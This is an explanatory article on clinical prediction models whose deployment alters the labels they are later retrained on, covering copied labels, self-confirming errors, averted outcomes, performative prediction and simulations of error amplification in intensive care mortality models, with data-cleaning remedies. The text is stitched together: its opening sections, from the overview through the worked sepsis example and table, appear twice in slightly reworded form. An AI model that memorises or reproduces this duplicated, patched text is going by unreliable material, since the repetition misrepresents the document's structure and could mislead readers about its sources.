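# Clinical AI retrained on decisions clinicians made with AI assistance

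## How a deployed model changes the labels it is later trained on

A clinical prediction model takes information about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or a scan, and returns a diagnosis or the probability of a future event, such as death in hospital, septic shock or readmission within a month. Hospitals use these models to help decide whom to watch, treat or send home. Developers build them from the records of past patients and from time to time refit them to newer records. But the newer records come from wards where clinicians have been acting on the model's output. The old model therefore partly determines what those clinicians write down and which of their patients fall ill, and the new model learns from both.

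### Training, labels and retraining

To train a model, developers collect many past records and split each into predictors, the information the model will be allowed to use, and a label, the recorded answer it learns to predict. A fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels, and the developers then check the result on patients they had set aside. The procedure compares predictions only with the recorded labels, not with what was actually wrong with the patients.

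Labels were unreliable long before clinicians had AI to consult. In *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) point out that a diagnostic code for pneumonia may mean only that somebody screened the patient for it. They also warn against treating clinicians' actions as correct answers, since a model trained that way may only predict what another doctor would have done. Death is a more reliable label than a diagnosis because recording it takes hardly any judgement, but treatment still affects who dies.

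A model stays the same after deployment while the hospital around it changes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for such changes in the records of 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020, using a model that predicted death within two weeks. They found shifts between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, and during the first wave of COVID-19. At one hospital, the number of orders for two blood tests changed, and the model became markedly worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease by risk of death. Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which sounds like a bigger change, but the researchers detected no shift. It is hard to predict which changes will hurt a model's performance, which is a good part of the reason to monitor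 and update models.

A deployed model can be updated in several ways. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review of tools for diabetic kidney disease, recommends first correcting the intercept and slope, which moves all the predicted risks up or down or spreads them apart. If that fails, it recommends partially or fully retraining the model on newer data. Subasri and colleagues tested two approaches, updating at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days and updating whenever their detector found a shift, and the shift-triggered version improved performance during the pandemic. However, they simulated both on past records, so no clinician was acting on the model's scores and the scores could not have altered the labels.

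Once deployed, a model can change the labels it is later trained on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of research on predictions that influence what they predict, distinguishes shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from shifts caused by the deployed model. Retraining is a sensible response to an ageing population, but when the model caused the shift, retraining carries its influence into the next version.

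### How hospitals measure performance

Most models return a risk between 0 and 100%, and the hospital chooses a threshold above which the system flags the patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags, and specificity is one minus that rate. All three depend on the threshold.

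The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Halving every predicted risk would therefore leave the AUC unchanged. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, would reveal that kind of error. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* illustrates calibration with an example in which 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the event.

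These measures all compare predictions with labels, so wrong labels make them inaccurate and can make the model look better or worse than it is.

### Three routes to a contaminated label

A contaminated label is one that would have been different if the model had not been in use. The model can contaminate labels in three ways, which do not all push the next model in the same direction.

The simplest way a deployed model changes later training labels is through copied labels, where clinicians record the AI's answer as their own judgement. For example, a radiologist who would have called a head scan clear sees the AI's mark on it and reports a small bleed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement would have been right, makes this more likely. Copied labels push the next model towards the old model's answers, including its errors. A copied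 false alarm raises the predicted risk for similar patients, and a copied false all-clear lowers it. Copying can occur only where the label is someone's judgement, as in imaging, and not where it is a recorded outcome such as death. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a platform on which radiologists label new scans and adjust the outlines on them, and these cases are used for retraining almost immediately. The guide discourages unsupervised retraining in health care and calls for disciplined human oversight, but this protects the labels only to the extent that the radiologist's judgement remains independent of the AI's.

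A self-confirming error is a wrong prediction that leads to care which makes it come true. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that estimates 9% survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The unit offers ECMO (a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body) only when estimated survival is above 10%, so a patient whom ECMO would have saved dies without it. Retraining then makes the error larger. The new data include a group in which nobody received ECMO and nobody survived, so the model's estimate drops from 9% to 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save many of these patients, but retraining cannot reflect the improvement because the records contain no transplant patient who received it.

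An averted outcome occurs when a correct warning leads to treatment that prevents the event, so the record shows no event. Some authors call this label inversion. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, the ward team gives fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure holds. The next model learns that similar patients do well, so it gives them a lower risk estimate. That estimate may be accurate for patients who get fluids and hydrocortisone in time, but it is dangerous to use it to decide who needs them.

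The general name for all this is performative prediction: prediction that changes the distribution of the data it is about. Fybish and Susnjak set out the usual formalism. Write *θ* for the model's parameters and *D(θ)* for the distribution of patients and outcomes that results from deploying it. The performative risk is then

PR(*θ*) = E<sub>z ~ D(θ)</sub> [ℓ(*z*; *θ*)],

the average loss ℓ, or prediction error, over cases *z* drawn from the world that the model has helped to make. Ordinary training assumes one fixed distribution. Retraining a deployed model fits new parameters to data from *D(θ)* with the old parameters inside the brackets.

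A low performative risk does not prove that care was good. The ECMO model scores very well on *D(θ)* because the patients it predicted would die did die, while the sepsis model scores badly because the patients it flagged recovered. Balcarcel and colleagues conclude that the models paired with the most successful treatments may show the lowest accuracy once in use. They suggest recording how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations, since apparent failure combined with high adherence could be a sign of success.

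### A worked example

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis under the care they would have received without the model. The model flags 80 of those 100, a sensitivity of 80%, and 180 of the other 900, a false positive rate of 20%. Clinicians accept some of the false alarms and record a sepsis diagnosis for 18 patients who do not have it. Prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of the 80 correctly flagged patients. The effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that were acted on and prevented the outcome, is 25%.

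| Group | Patients | Events without the model | Events in the record | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have sepsis, flagged | 80 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Would have sepsis, not flagged | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Would not have sepsis, flagged | 180 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Would not have sepsis, not flagged | 720 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 98 | 38 |

The number of events fell only from 100 to 98, but 38 labels are wrong. A hospital that checked the model against this record would find very little wrong. It would measure a sensitivity of 79.6% (78 of 98) and a false positive rate of 20.2% (182 of 902). Calibration among the flagged patients would also look fine, with a recorded event rate of 30.0%, where the rate without the model would have been 30.8%.

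The two kinds of error mask each other because they change the event count in opposite directions. With only the averted outcomes, the record would show 80 events and the flagged patients' event rate would fall to 23%, so an analyst would probably conclude that the model overestimates risk. With only the copied false alarms, the record would show 118 events. With both, the record looks normal. I chose the numbers to produce this result, and the errors in a real hospital would balance this closely only by chance.

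## How a deployed model changes the labels it is later trained on

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that takes information about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or a scan, and returns a diagnosis or the probability of a future event, such as death in hospital, septic shock or readmission within a month. Hospitals use these models to help decide whom to watch, treat or send home. Developers train them on the records of past patients and from time to time retrain them on newer records. But the newer records come from wards where clinicians have seen the model's output and acted on it. The old model therefore influences what clinicians write down and which patients fall ill, and the new model is trained on the resulting records.

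### Training, labels and retraining

To train a model, developers collect many past records and split each one into predictors, the information the model may use, and a label, the recorded answer it learns to predict. A fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels, and the developers then check the result on patients they had set aside. The procedure has access only to the labels, not to what was actually wrong with the patients.

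Clinical labels were unreliable long before clinicians used AI. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) points out that a diagnostic code for pneumonia may mean only that someone screened the patient for it. The paper also warns against treating clinicians' actions as correct labels, because a model trained on them may only predict what another doctor would have done. Death is a more reliable label than a diagnosis because recording it involves hardly any judgement, but treatment still affects who dies.

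A deployed model stays fixed while the hospital around it changes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for such changes in the records of 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020, using a model that predicted death within two weeks. They found shifts between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, and during the first wave of COVID-19. At one hospital, the number of orders for two blood tests changed, and the model became worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease. The researchers detected no shift at two other hospitals that moved to a more sensitive troponin test, although that sounds like a bigger change. It is hard to predict which changes will make a model worse, and this is a large part of the reason to monitor and update models.

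Updating a deployed model can mean anything from a small correction to a complete refit. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a paper on diabetic kidney disease, recommends first correcting the intercept and slope, which moves all the predicted risks up or down or stretches them apart. It recommends escalating to partial or full retraining, which fits the model again on newer data, only after that. Subasri and colleagues tried updating at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days and also updating whenever their detector found a shift, and the shift-triggered updates improved performance during the pandemic. But they simulated both approaches on past records, with no clinician acting on the model's scores, so the scores could not have altered the labels.

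A model in live use can change the labels it is later trained on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of work on predictions that influence what they predict, separates shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from shifts that the deployed model causes. Retraining is a sensible response to an ageing population, but when the model caused the shift, retraining carries its influence into the next version.

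### How hospitals measure performance

Most models return a risk between 0 and 100%, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which the model flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags, and specificity is one minus that rate. All three depend on the threshold.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The changes in blood-test ordering that Subasri and colleagues found lowered their model's AUC by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease, which is a large drop. Halving every predicted risk would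 not change the AUC. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, would detect that kind of error. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* illustrates calibration with an example in which 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the event.

These measures all compare predictions with labels, so errors in the labels distort the results and can make the model look better or worse than it is.

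### Three routes to a contaminated label

A label is contaminated if it would have been different had the model not been in use. This can happen in three ways, which do not all shift the next model in the same direction.

The simplest way a deployed model changes later labels is through copied labels, where clinicians record the AI's answer as their own judgement. For example, a radiologist who would have called a head scan clear sees the AI's mark on it and reports a small bleed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement would have been right, makes this more likely. Training on copied labels pulls the next model towards the old model's answers, including its mistakes. Copied false alarms raise the predicted risk for similar patients, and copied false all-clears lower it. Labels can be copied this way only when they record someone's judgement,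 as in imaging, rather than an event such as death. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes one platform on which radiologists label new scans and adjust the outlines drawn on them, and these cases are used for retraining almost immediately. The guide calls for disciplined human oversight of this process, but oversight protects the labels only to the extent that radiologists' judgement stays independent of the AI's.

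A self-confirming error is a wrong prediction that leads to care which makes it come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A model estimates that a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure has a 9% chance of survival. The unit withholds ECMO (a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body) from anyone below 10%, so a patient whom ECMO might have saved dies without it. Retraining then makes the error larger. In the new data, no such patient received ECMO and none survived, so the model's estimate drops from 9% to 0%. Even if ECMO has meanwhile improved enough to save many of these patients, retraining cannot detect the improvement, because the new records contain no transplant patient who received it.

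An averted outcome occurs when a correct warning leads to treatment that prevents the event, so the record shows no event. Some authors call this a label inversion. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, the ward team responds with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. The next model learns that patients like this one do well, so it estimates a lower risk for them. That estimate may be accurate for patients who get fluids and hydrocortisone in time, but it is dangerous to use it to decide who needs them.

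The general name for all this is performative prediction: prediction that changes the distribution of the data it is about. Fybish and Susnjak set out the usual formalism. Write *θ* for the model's parameters and *D(θ)* for the distribution of patients and outcomes that results from deploying it. The performative risk is then

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D(θ)*,

which is the average loss ℓ, or prediction error, over cases *z* from the world that the model has helped to make. Ordinary training assumes one fixed distribution. Retraining a deployed model fits new parameters to data from *D(θ)* with the old parameters inside the brackets.

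Low performative risk does not prove that care was good. The ECMO model scores very well on *D(θ)* because the patients it predicted would die did die, while the sepsis model scores badly because the patients it flagged recovered. Balcarcel and colleagues conclude that models backed by the most successful treatments may have the lowest accuracy once in use. They suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations, since a model that appears to fail despite high adherence could in fact be working.

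### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would develop sepsis if clinicians treated them without the model. The model flags 80 of those 100, a sensitivity of 80%, and 180 of the other 900, a false positive rate of 20%. Clinicians accept some of the false alarms and record a sepsis diagnosis for 18 patients who do not have it. Prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of the 80 correctly flagged patients. The effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that led clinicians to prevent the outcome, is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

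| Group | Patients | Events without the model | Events in the record | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have sepsis, flagged | 80 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Would have sepsis, not flagged | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Would not have sepsis, flagged | 180 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Would not have sepsis, not flagged | 720 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 98 | 38 |

The number of events has fallen only from 100 to 98, yet 38 labels are incorrect. A hospital that checked the model against this record would find very little wrong. Measured sensitivity is 78 out of 98 (79.6%), and the measured false positive rate is 182 out of 902 (20.2%). The event rate among flagged patients is 30.0%, close to the 30.8% it would have been without the model.

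The two kinds of error offset each other in the totals. If averted outcomes were the only errors, the record would show 80 events and the event rate among flagged patients would fall to 23%, so an analyst would probably conclude that the model overestimates risk. If copied false alarms were the only errors, the record would show 118 events. The errors would rarely balance this closely in a real hospital, but any mixture of the two will make the totals look more accurate than the labels are.

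The errors do not cancel in retraining, because they belong to different patients. All 38 errors are among the 260 patients the model flagged, and they affect about one in seven of them. Suppose the 20 prevented cases were mostly people with urinary infections, in whom early antibiotics worked well, and the 18 copied diagnoses were mostly people with a fast heart rate after surgery. The next model would then underestimate risk for patients with urinary infections and overestimate it for patients with a fast heart rate after surgery.

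Of the 182 flagged patients recorded without sepsis, 162 were false alarms and 20 would have developed sepsis without treatment. All 182 have the same label, so no one can tell the two groups apart from the labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) observes that treatment removes the event that would have shown whether the prediction was right. An untreated comparison group could provide the missing evidence, but the same review notes that ethics, regulation or clinical practice may rule one out.

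### Where the concern came from

In the best-known case of treatment misleading a clinical model, the model had not been deployed. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. But a rule-learning system in the same project had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

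Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia died less often than other patients because they usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk and, since nobody could interpret the networks, that they might have learned other rules like it. The team therefore chose logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma rule too, but a person could see the weight on asthma and change it.

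Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to one of the project's datasets, which included 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The model had the best AUC of the methods they compared, 0.857, but this did not reveal the problem because the test patients came from the same dataset and so had the same pattern.

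These labels were not contaminated in the sense defined above, since the patients did survive and no model had influenced their care. The case still shows how treatment can avert the outcome a model is trained to predict, though here ordinary clinical judgement prompted the treatment instead of an alert. If hospitals had used the model and sent asthmatics home, more of them would presumably have died, and a retrained model would have predicted higher risk for patients with asthma. Hospitals would then have gone back to admitting asthmatics, and the next version could have predicted lower risk for them again.

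Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) did much to raise concern about deployed models in particular with *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. They argued that the more a model and the treatment attached to it improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade, because good treatment breaks the link between the predictors and the outcome. Refitting, the standard response to degradation, may therefore not be the best one. They proposed that developers include the interventions in the model along with the outcome, and that hospitals monitor performance closely.

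Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) replied within days in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*. They agreed about the problem but argued that modelling the interventions directly is not enough, because a clinician deciding whether to intervene needs to know the patient's risk without intervention. Estimating that risk is a causal question and requires causal methods. Later papers call this prediction under interventions.

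*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to show why adding treatment to the model as another predictor can fail. A New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk includes blood pressure medication among its predictors. It gives a five-year risk of 11% for one woman who smokes and takes the medication, and 8% if the medication is changed to "no" and everything else stays the same. The more likely explanation is that past high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led both to prescriptions and to heart disease, so the lower figure is not a reason for her to stop taking the medication.

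Sperrin and colleagues also argued, in a short letter without data, that a model that ignores the effect of past treatment will class some high-risk patients as low risk, because similar patients received treatment that lowered their risk. They said the problem becomes more pronounced when developers update a successful model. They favoured continuous updating, to shorten the delay between a model's decline and its repair, but only in combination with causal methods. Without those methods, more frequent updating would just train the model on the contaminated labels sooner.

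## An intensive care mortality model updated on its own false alarms

Sperrin and colleagues warned, without data, that updating a successful model can make matters worse. A year later, a group at the University of Toronto produced supporting data by simulation. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, took two decades of intensive care records, let a mortality model alter the labels, and repeatedly updated the model on the altered labels. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same records to study which design choices speed up the damage and whether cleaning the data can repair it. The group named the effect error amplification: a model gets worse because its developers update it on labels contaminated by its own mistakes, until it predicts its own output instead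 of the patient's outcome. Both papers use only past records, so no clinician saw the scores.

### The scenario and the records

Suppose a model in an intensive care unit predicts that a patient will die when treatment would save her. The doctors trust the model and switch to palliative care, which relieves pain but is not meant to cure, and she dies. The hospital records a death, as the model predicted. This is a self-confirming error, and Fybish and Susnjak use the same kind of mortality model as their running example.

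Adam and colleagues assumed that only false positives can change a label in this way. They reasoned that a patient whom the model wrongly predicts will survive gets treatment and dies anyway, so that record is correct.

The study used 31,269 stays of at least 48 hours from MIMIC-IV, a research database of intensive care stays at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 1996 and 2019. Mortality was about 10%. The model predicted death from 47 variables, mostly vital signs and blood tests from the first 48 hours. The database gives inexact years to protect patients' privacy, so the year-by-year results correspond only roughly to calendar years.

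### One round of updating

The simulation repeats the same few steps for each new batch of patients.

1. The researchers train a model on the earliest records and choose a threshold at which it flags, in most runs, 20% of the patients who survived.
2. The model scores the next batch of patients.
3. Deaths stay deaths in the record, whatever the model predicted, and survivors whom the model did not flag stay survivors.
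4. For each survivor whom the model did flag, the program makes a random draw. With a probability equal to the trust level it changes the label to a death, and otherwise it leaves the label alone.
5. The researchers update the model on this batch and reset the threshold, aiming for the original false positive rate on the old and new records together.
6. They measure the updated model on separate patients whose labels nobody has altered, and then move on to the next batch.

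At a trust level of 100%, the program records every false alarm as a death. It does this with a rule that copies the false alarm into the label, and it does not simulate palliative care or dying patients. The same rule would equally well describe a radiologist who accepts every false mark on a scan.

### More false alarms at the same AUC

When a logistic regression model started with a false positive rate of 20%, that rate kept rising over about 50 updates while the AUC stayed level. Adam and colleagues explain that the boundary between predicted deaths and predicted survivors moves towards the survivors, but the ranking of patients, which determines the AUC, stays roughly the same.

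A simplified calculation, which does not come from the paper, shows how large this effect can be. It assumes that updating does not change how the model ranks patients, that clinicians act on every alarm, and that the developers use only the latest year's records. In the first year, the model flags the top-scoring 20% of the patients who would have survived, and all of them are recorded as deaths. The recorded survivors are now the lower-scoring 80%. To flag 20% of those, the developers have to lower the threshold, which adds another 16% of the true survivors and raises the true false positive rate to 36%. The next two updates raise it to 49% and 59%. The developers still measure a rate of 20% each time they set the threshold, and the AUC on correct labels does not change.

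The false positive rate rose faster when the researchers left the threshold fixed after the first training, so resetting the threshold is not the root cause. The extra deaths in the data raise the predicted risks, which pushes more patients over a fixed threshold.

Under error amplification, the AUC stayed level for logistic regression but fell for a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) in the same paper. The paper compares three versions of the forest. One was trained on records from 1996 and 1997 and never changed. Another was updated yearly with correct labels and did much better than the static one. The third was updated yearly under the feedback loop and did worse than the static one. Newer data helped on these records, but under these assumptions the contaminated labels lowered performance by more than the newer data raised it. The AUC also fell in the 2022 experiments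 with neural networks. A hospital might not notice these declines. Adam and colleagues warn that performance measured against its own contaminated labels can look stable or even improved.

The rise in false positives depends heavily on how developers update the model. In a comparison of five update schemes with logistic regression, the false positive rate rose fastest when each update was a single small adjustment based on only the newest batch, and slowest when each update used the original training data and everything collected since. Refitting on only the past year of data was among the worst schemes, although an earlier analysis of the same hospital's records had recommended it because it adapted fastest after the hospital changed its record system in 2008. Including old data slows both the spread of contaminated labels and the model's adaptation to real changes, so no scheme is a safe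 default for a developer who sees performance shift and does not know the cause.

### Sceptical clinicians

The researchers also lowered trust to between 50% and 90% and gave the simulated clinicians a false positive rate of their own, initially 20%. The less the clinicians trusted the model, the more slowly its false positive rate rose. In the simplified calculation above, one update at 50% trust raises the rate from 20% to 28% instead of 36%. Lowering the clinicians' own false positive rate to 10%, 5% or 1% changed the curves very little, and the model's error rate had a much larger effect.

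Real clinicians would presumably lose faith in a model that raised many false alarms, so Adam and colleagues also tried "conditional trust", setting the trust level to one minus the model's latest false positive rate. This slowed the rise for XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before. It did not work for the random forest. To avoid giving the simulated clinicians contaminated figures, the researchers calculated trust from the false positive rate on the original training records. The random forest's threshold rose quickly as the new data came in, which lowered its false positive rate on the old records, so the simulated clinicians trusted it more while it was getting worse on new patients. This was a favourable test, since clinicians on a real ward do not have an uncontaminated false positive rate.

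### How many labels become contaminated

The 2022 paper contains a formula for the number of contaminated labels, and it is easy to derive. Write γ for the false positive rate and *M* for the number of new patients who would have survived without the model. If clinicians act on every alarm, γ*M* of these patients enter the record as deaths, and the number of recorded survivors is

*N*⁻ = *M*(1 − γ).

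A hospital can count *N*⁻ but not *M*. Rearranging gives *M* = *N*⁻/(1 − γ), and the number of contaminated labels is the difference between the two:

*C* = *M* − *N*⁻ = γ*N*⁻/(1 − γ).

To get the contaminated share of the training data, divide *C* by the total number of old and new records.

In an example with 10,000 original records and 20,000 new ones, 18,000 of the new records belong to patients who would have survived. At a false positive rate of 0.2, 3,600 of these patients are recorded as deaths and 14,400 as survivors. The formula gives the same answer from the recorded survivors: 0.2 × 14,400 / 0.8 = 3,600. Using the 18,000 true survivors instead would wrongly give 4,500. The false deaths make up 12% of all 30,000 records, but 64% of the 5,600 deaths in the new records, because only 2,000 of those are genuine.

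The next table shows variations of the example. For partial adoption, the derivation is the same except that γ is multiplied by the share of false alarms that clinicians act on.

| False positive rate | False alarms acted on | Contaminated labels | Share of all 30,000 records | Share of new deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 3,600 | 12% | 64% |
| 20% | 50% | 1,800 | 6% | 47% |
| 9% | 100% | 1,620 | 5.4% | 45% |
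| 1% | 100% | 180 | 0.6% | 8% |

The rarer the outcome, the fewer false alarms it takes to outnumber the real cases. Adam and colleagues point out that if 99% of patients do not have the outcome, a false positive rate of only 1% makes 0.99% of the labels wrong. Only 1% of patients have the outcome, so about half of the recorded cases would be false.

The formula also helps explain why keeping the old data matters. Halfway through the example, after 10,000 new records have been added, 1,800 of 20,000 labels are contaminated, or 9%. At the end the share is 12%. If the developers had discarded the original records, it would be 18%. These figures assume that γ stays constant, which holds if all 20,000 new records arrive before the first update. If the developers update the model along the way and the false positive rate rises, as it did in the simulations, later batches will contain more contaminated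 labels than the formula predicts.

### A test based on sensitivity

A contaminated label of this kind always matches the model's prediction, since the model predicted a death and the record shows one. Measured sensitivity (the true positive rate) should therefore rise after deployment. Suppose the model in the example flags 1,400 of the 2,000 patients who would die anyway, a sensitivity of 70%. After deployment the record shows 5,600 deaths, of which the model flagged 5,000, so measured sensitivity rises to 89% even though the model has not improved.

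Adam and colleagues propose comparing sensitivity before and after deployment with a two-sample *t*-test, which estimates how likely a difference this large would be by chance. In an appendix, they report how many new records the test needed with XGBoost, this time without resetting the threshold.

| Initial false positive rate | Training records | New records needed | False positive rate by then |
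|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 25.4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 440 | 5.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 26.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 45.6% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 19.2% |

With 1,000 training records, the test gave a positive result before the false positive rate had changed. With 100, it also needed only a few dozen new records, but by then the false positive rate had at least doubled, because the first bad labels strongly affect a model trained on so few records. The researchers suggest that a hospital that gets a positive result should suspend the model while engineers change how clinicians use it.

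The small sample sizes depend on clinicians accepting every false alarm, and a hospital would probably need many more records if they accept only a few. Sensitivity can also rise for reasons unrelated to feedback, such as a change in the mix of patients. On the MIMIC-IV data, the AUC of the random forest that was never updated correlated with the share of patients in their forties (−0.65), even though there was no feedback loop. More seriously, averted outcomes lower sensitivity because they remove correctly flagged events from the record. The two kinds of error nearly balanced in the previous section's hypothetical sepsis group, so this test would have found nothing there.

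### Threshold, model size and update frequency

In 2022 Adam and colleagues studied choices that developers can make before deployment. They again used MIMIC-IV, with records from 1996 to 1998 as the original training data and yearly updates after that. This time they mostly used neural networks that predicted death within the next 48 hours. They also checked their results on two datasets from outside medicine, one on incomes and one on credit risk.

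Developers often choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged patients who really have the outcome). On the intensive care data, this threshold gave a false positive rate of 0.19. The researchers compared it with one that gave a rate of 0.09 and a slightly lower initial F1 score. On average, the model with fewer false alarms had the better AUC after 2002, and for the largest network it also ended with the better F1 score, despite starting lower. The researchers recommend asking clinicians for the lowest acceptable performance, simulating several contaminated updates for each threshold that meets it, and choosing the threshold with the best average performance over time. If there is too little data to simulate updates, they suggest using the acceptable threshold with the lowest false positive rate.

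In a simulation, they also tested whether it is better to prevent false alarms or to have clinicians reject them. One model had a false positive rate of 0.1, and all of its false alarms became labels. Another had a false positive rate of 0.2, but only half of its false alarms became labels. At the first update both had contaminated about the same number of labels, yet the second model deteriorated considerably less. Raising the alarm threshold removes only borderline false alarms, so the model's most confident mistakes still enter the training data. If clinicians reject false alarms at random, some survivors with high risk scores keep their correct labels, which gives the next model evidence against its predecessor's most confident errors.

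At a false positive rate of 0.1, the researchers saw no clear relationship between network size and deterioration. At 0.2, logistic regression deteriorated much less than the deeper networks, because a large network is flexible enough to fit the false labels along with the true ones. With correct labels, the largest network, which had four hidden layers, overtook logistic regression in about 2002, once enough data had accumulated. A developer who compared the models on clean historical data would therefore choose the one that deteriorates most after deployment.

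Two standard techniques, dropout and weight decay, offer a compromise by making it harder for a network to memorise individual records. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and weight decay penalises large weights. Both substantially reduced error amplification in the four-layer network at a false positive rate of 0.2, with dropout reducing it slightly more. They also improved the network's initial performance, so there is little reason not to use them.

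When the researchers kept all the data and added to it, updating after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 records made no significant difference. Frequent updates did considerably more damage when they used a sliding window, which drops the oldest records as new ones arrive. Once the original data had left the 5,000-record window, the model was training entirely on labels that earlier versions could have altered. The researchers shuffled the records for these experiments, which removed the changes over time that are the usual reason for updating often. The results therefore do not show that a hospital can keep its old data forever without drawbacks.

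### Cleaning the data

If developers could identify the contaminated labels, they could remove them and update safely. In the example with 20,000 new records, the model flagged 5,000 patients. All of them are recorded as deaths, and 3,600 of those deaths are false.

The crudest method, dropping every record the model flagged, did best. In the 2020 simulations it came closest to an ideal method that removes exactly the contaminated labels, and in 2022 it again came first on the intensive care data. In the example it would remove all 3,600 false deaths, but also the 1,400 genuine ones that the model had predicted correctly. Only 600 deaths would remain among 15,000 new records, a mortality of 4%, all of them patients the model had missed. The next version could then learn about typical high-risk patients only from the original data. Adam and colleagues found that the method improved the AUC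 on MIMIC-IV even with no feedback loop, when there were no contaminated labels to remove. They call its success highly dependent on the data, so it may not work as well at another hospital. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion for a model in clinical use, that removing potentially confounded outcomes may help.

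Random dropping did nearly as well in 2020. The developers compare the share of deaths in the new data with the share in the original data, treat the excess as false, and remove that many recorded deaths at random. In the example, this removes 3,600 of the 5,600 recorded deaths. About 1,290 of the remaining 2,000 are still false, down from 3,600.

Dropping low-confidence records did worse than random dropping in 2020, although it was expected to do better. The developers remove the lowest-scoring flagged records first because, if the model's probabilities are accurate, a flagged patient just above the threshold is more likely to be a false alarm than one far above it. Adam and colleagues suggest that the method's assumptions (accurate initial probabilities and no other change in the data) did not hold. A simpler explanation may be that the method removed fewer records. As printed, the procedure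 for low-confidence dropping multiplies the excess share of deaths by the number of flagged records, whereas random dropping multiplies it by the number of all new records. In the example the excess is 18 percentage points, so random dropping would remove 3,600 records and low-confidence dropping only 900. If the code followed the printed formula, the comparison was unfair.

The 2022 paper adds methods meant to identify records that harm the model. Leave-one-out valuation trains the model with and without a given record and compares the two versions on a trusted validation set. Data Shapley is more thorough and averages a record's effect over many subsets of the data. Both are so slow that the researchers tested them on only 200 new records at a time, and only on the income and credit data. They dropped both methods from the main comparison because the results did not justify the computing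 time.

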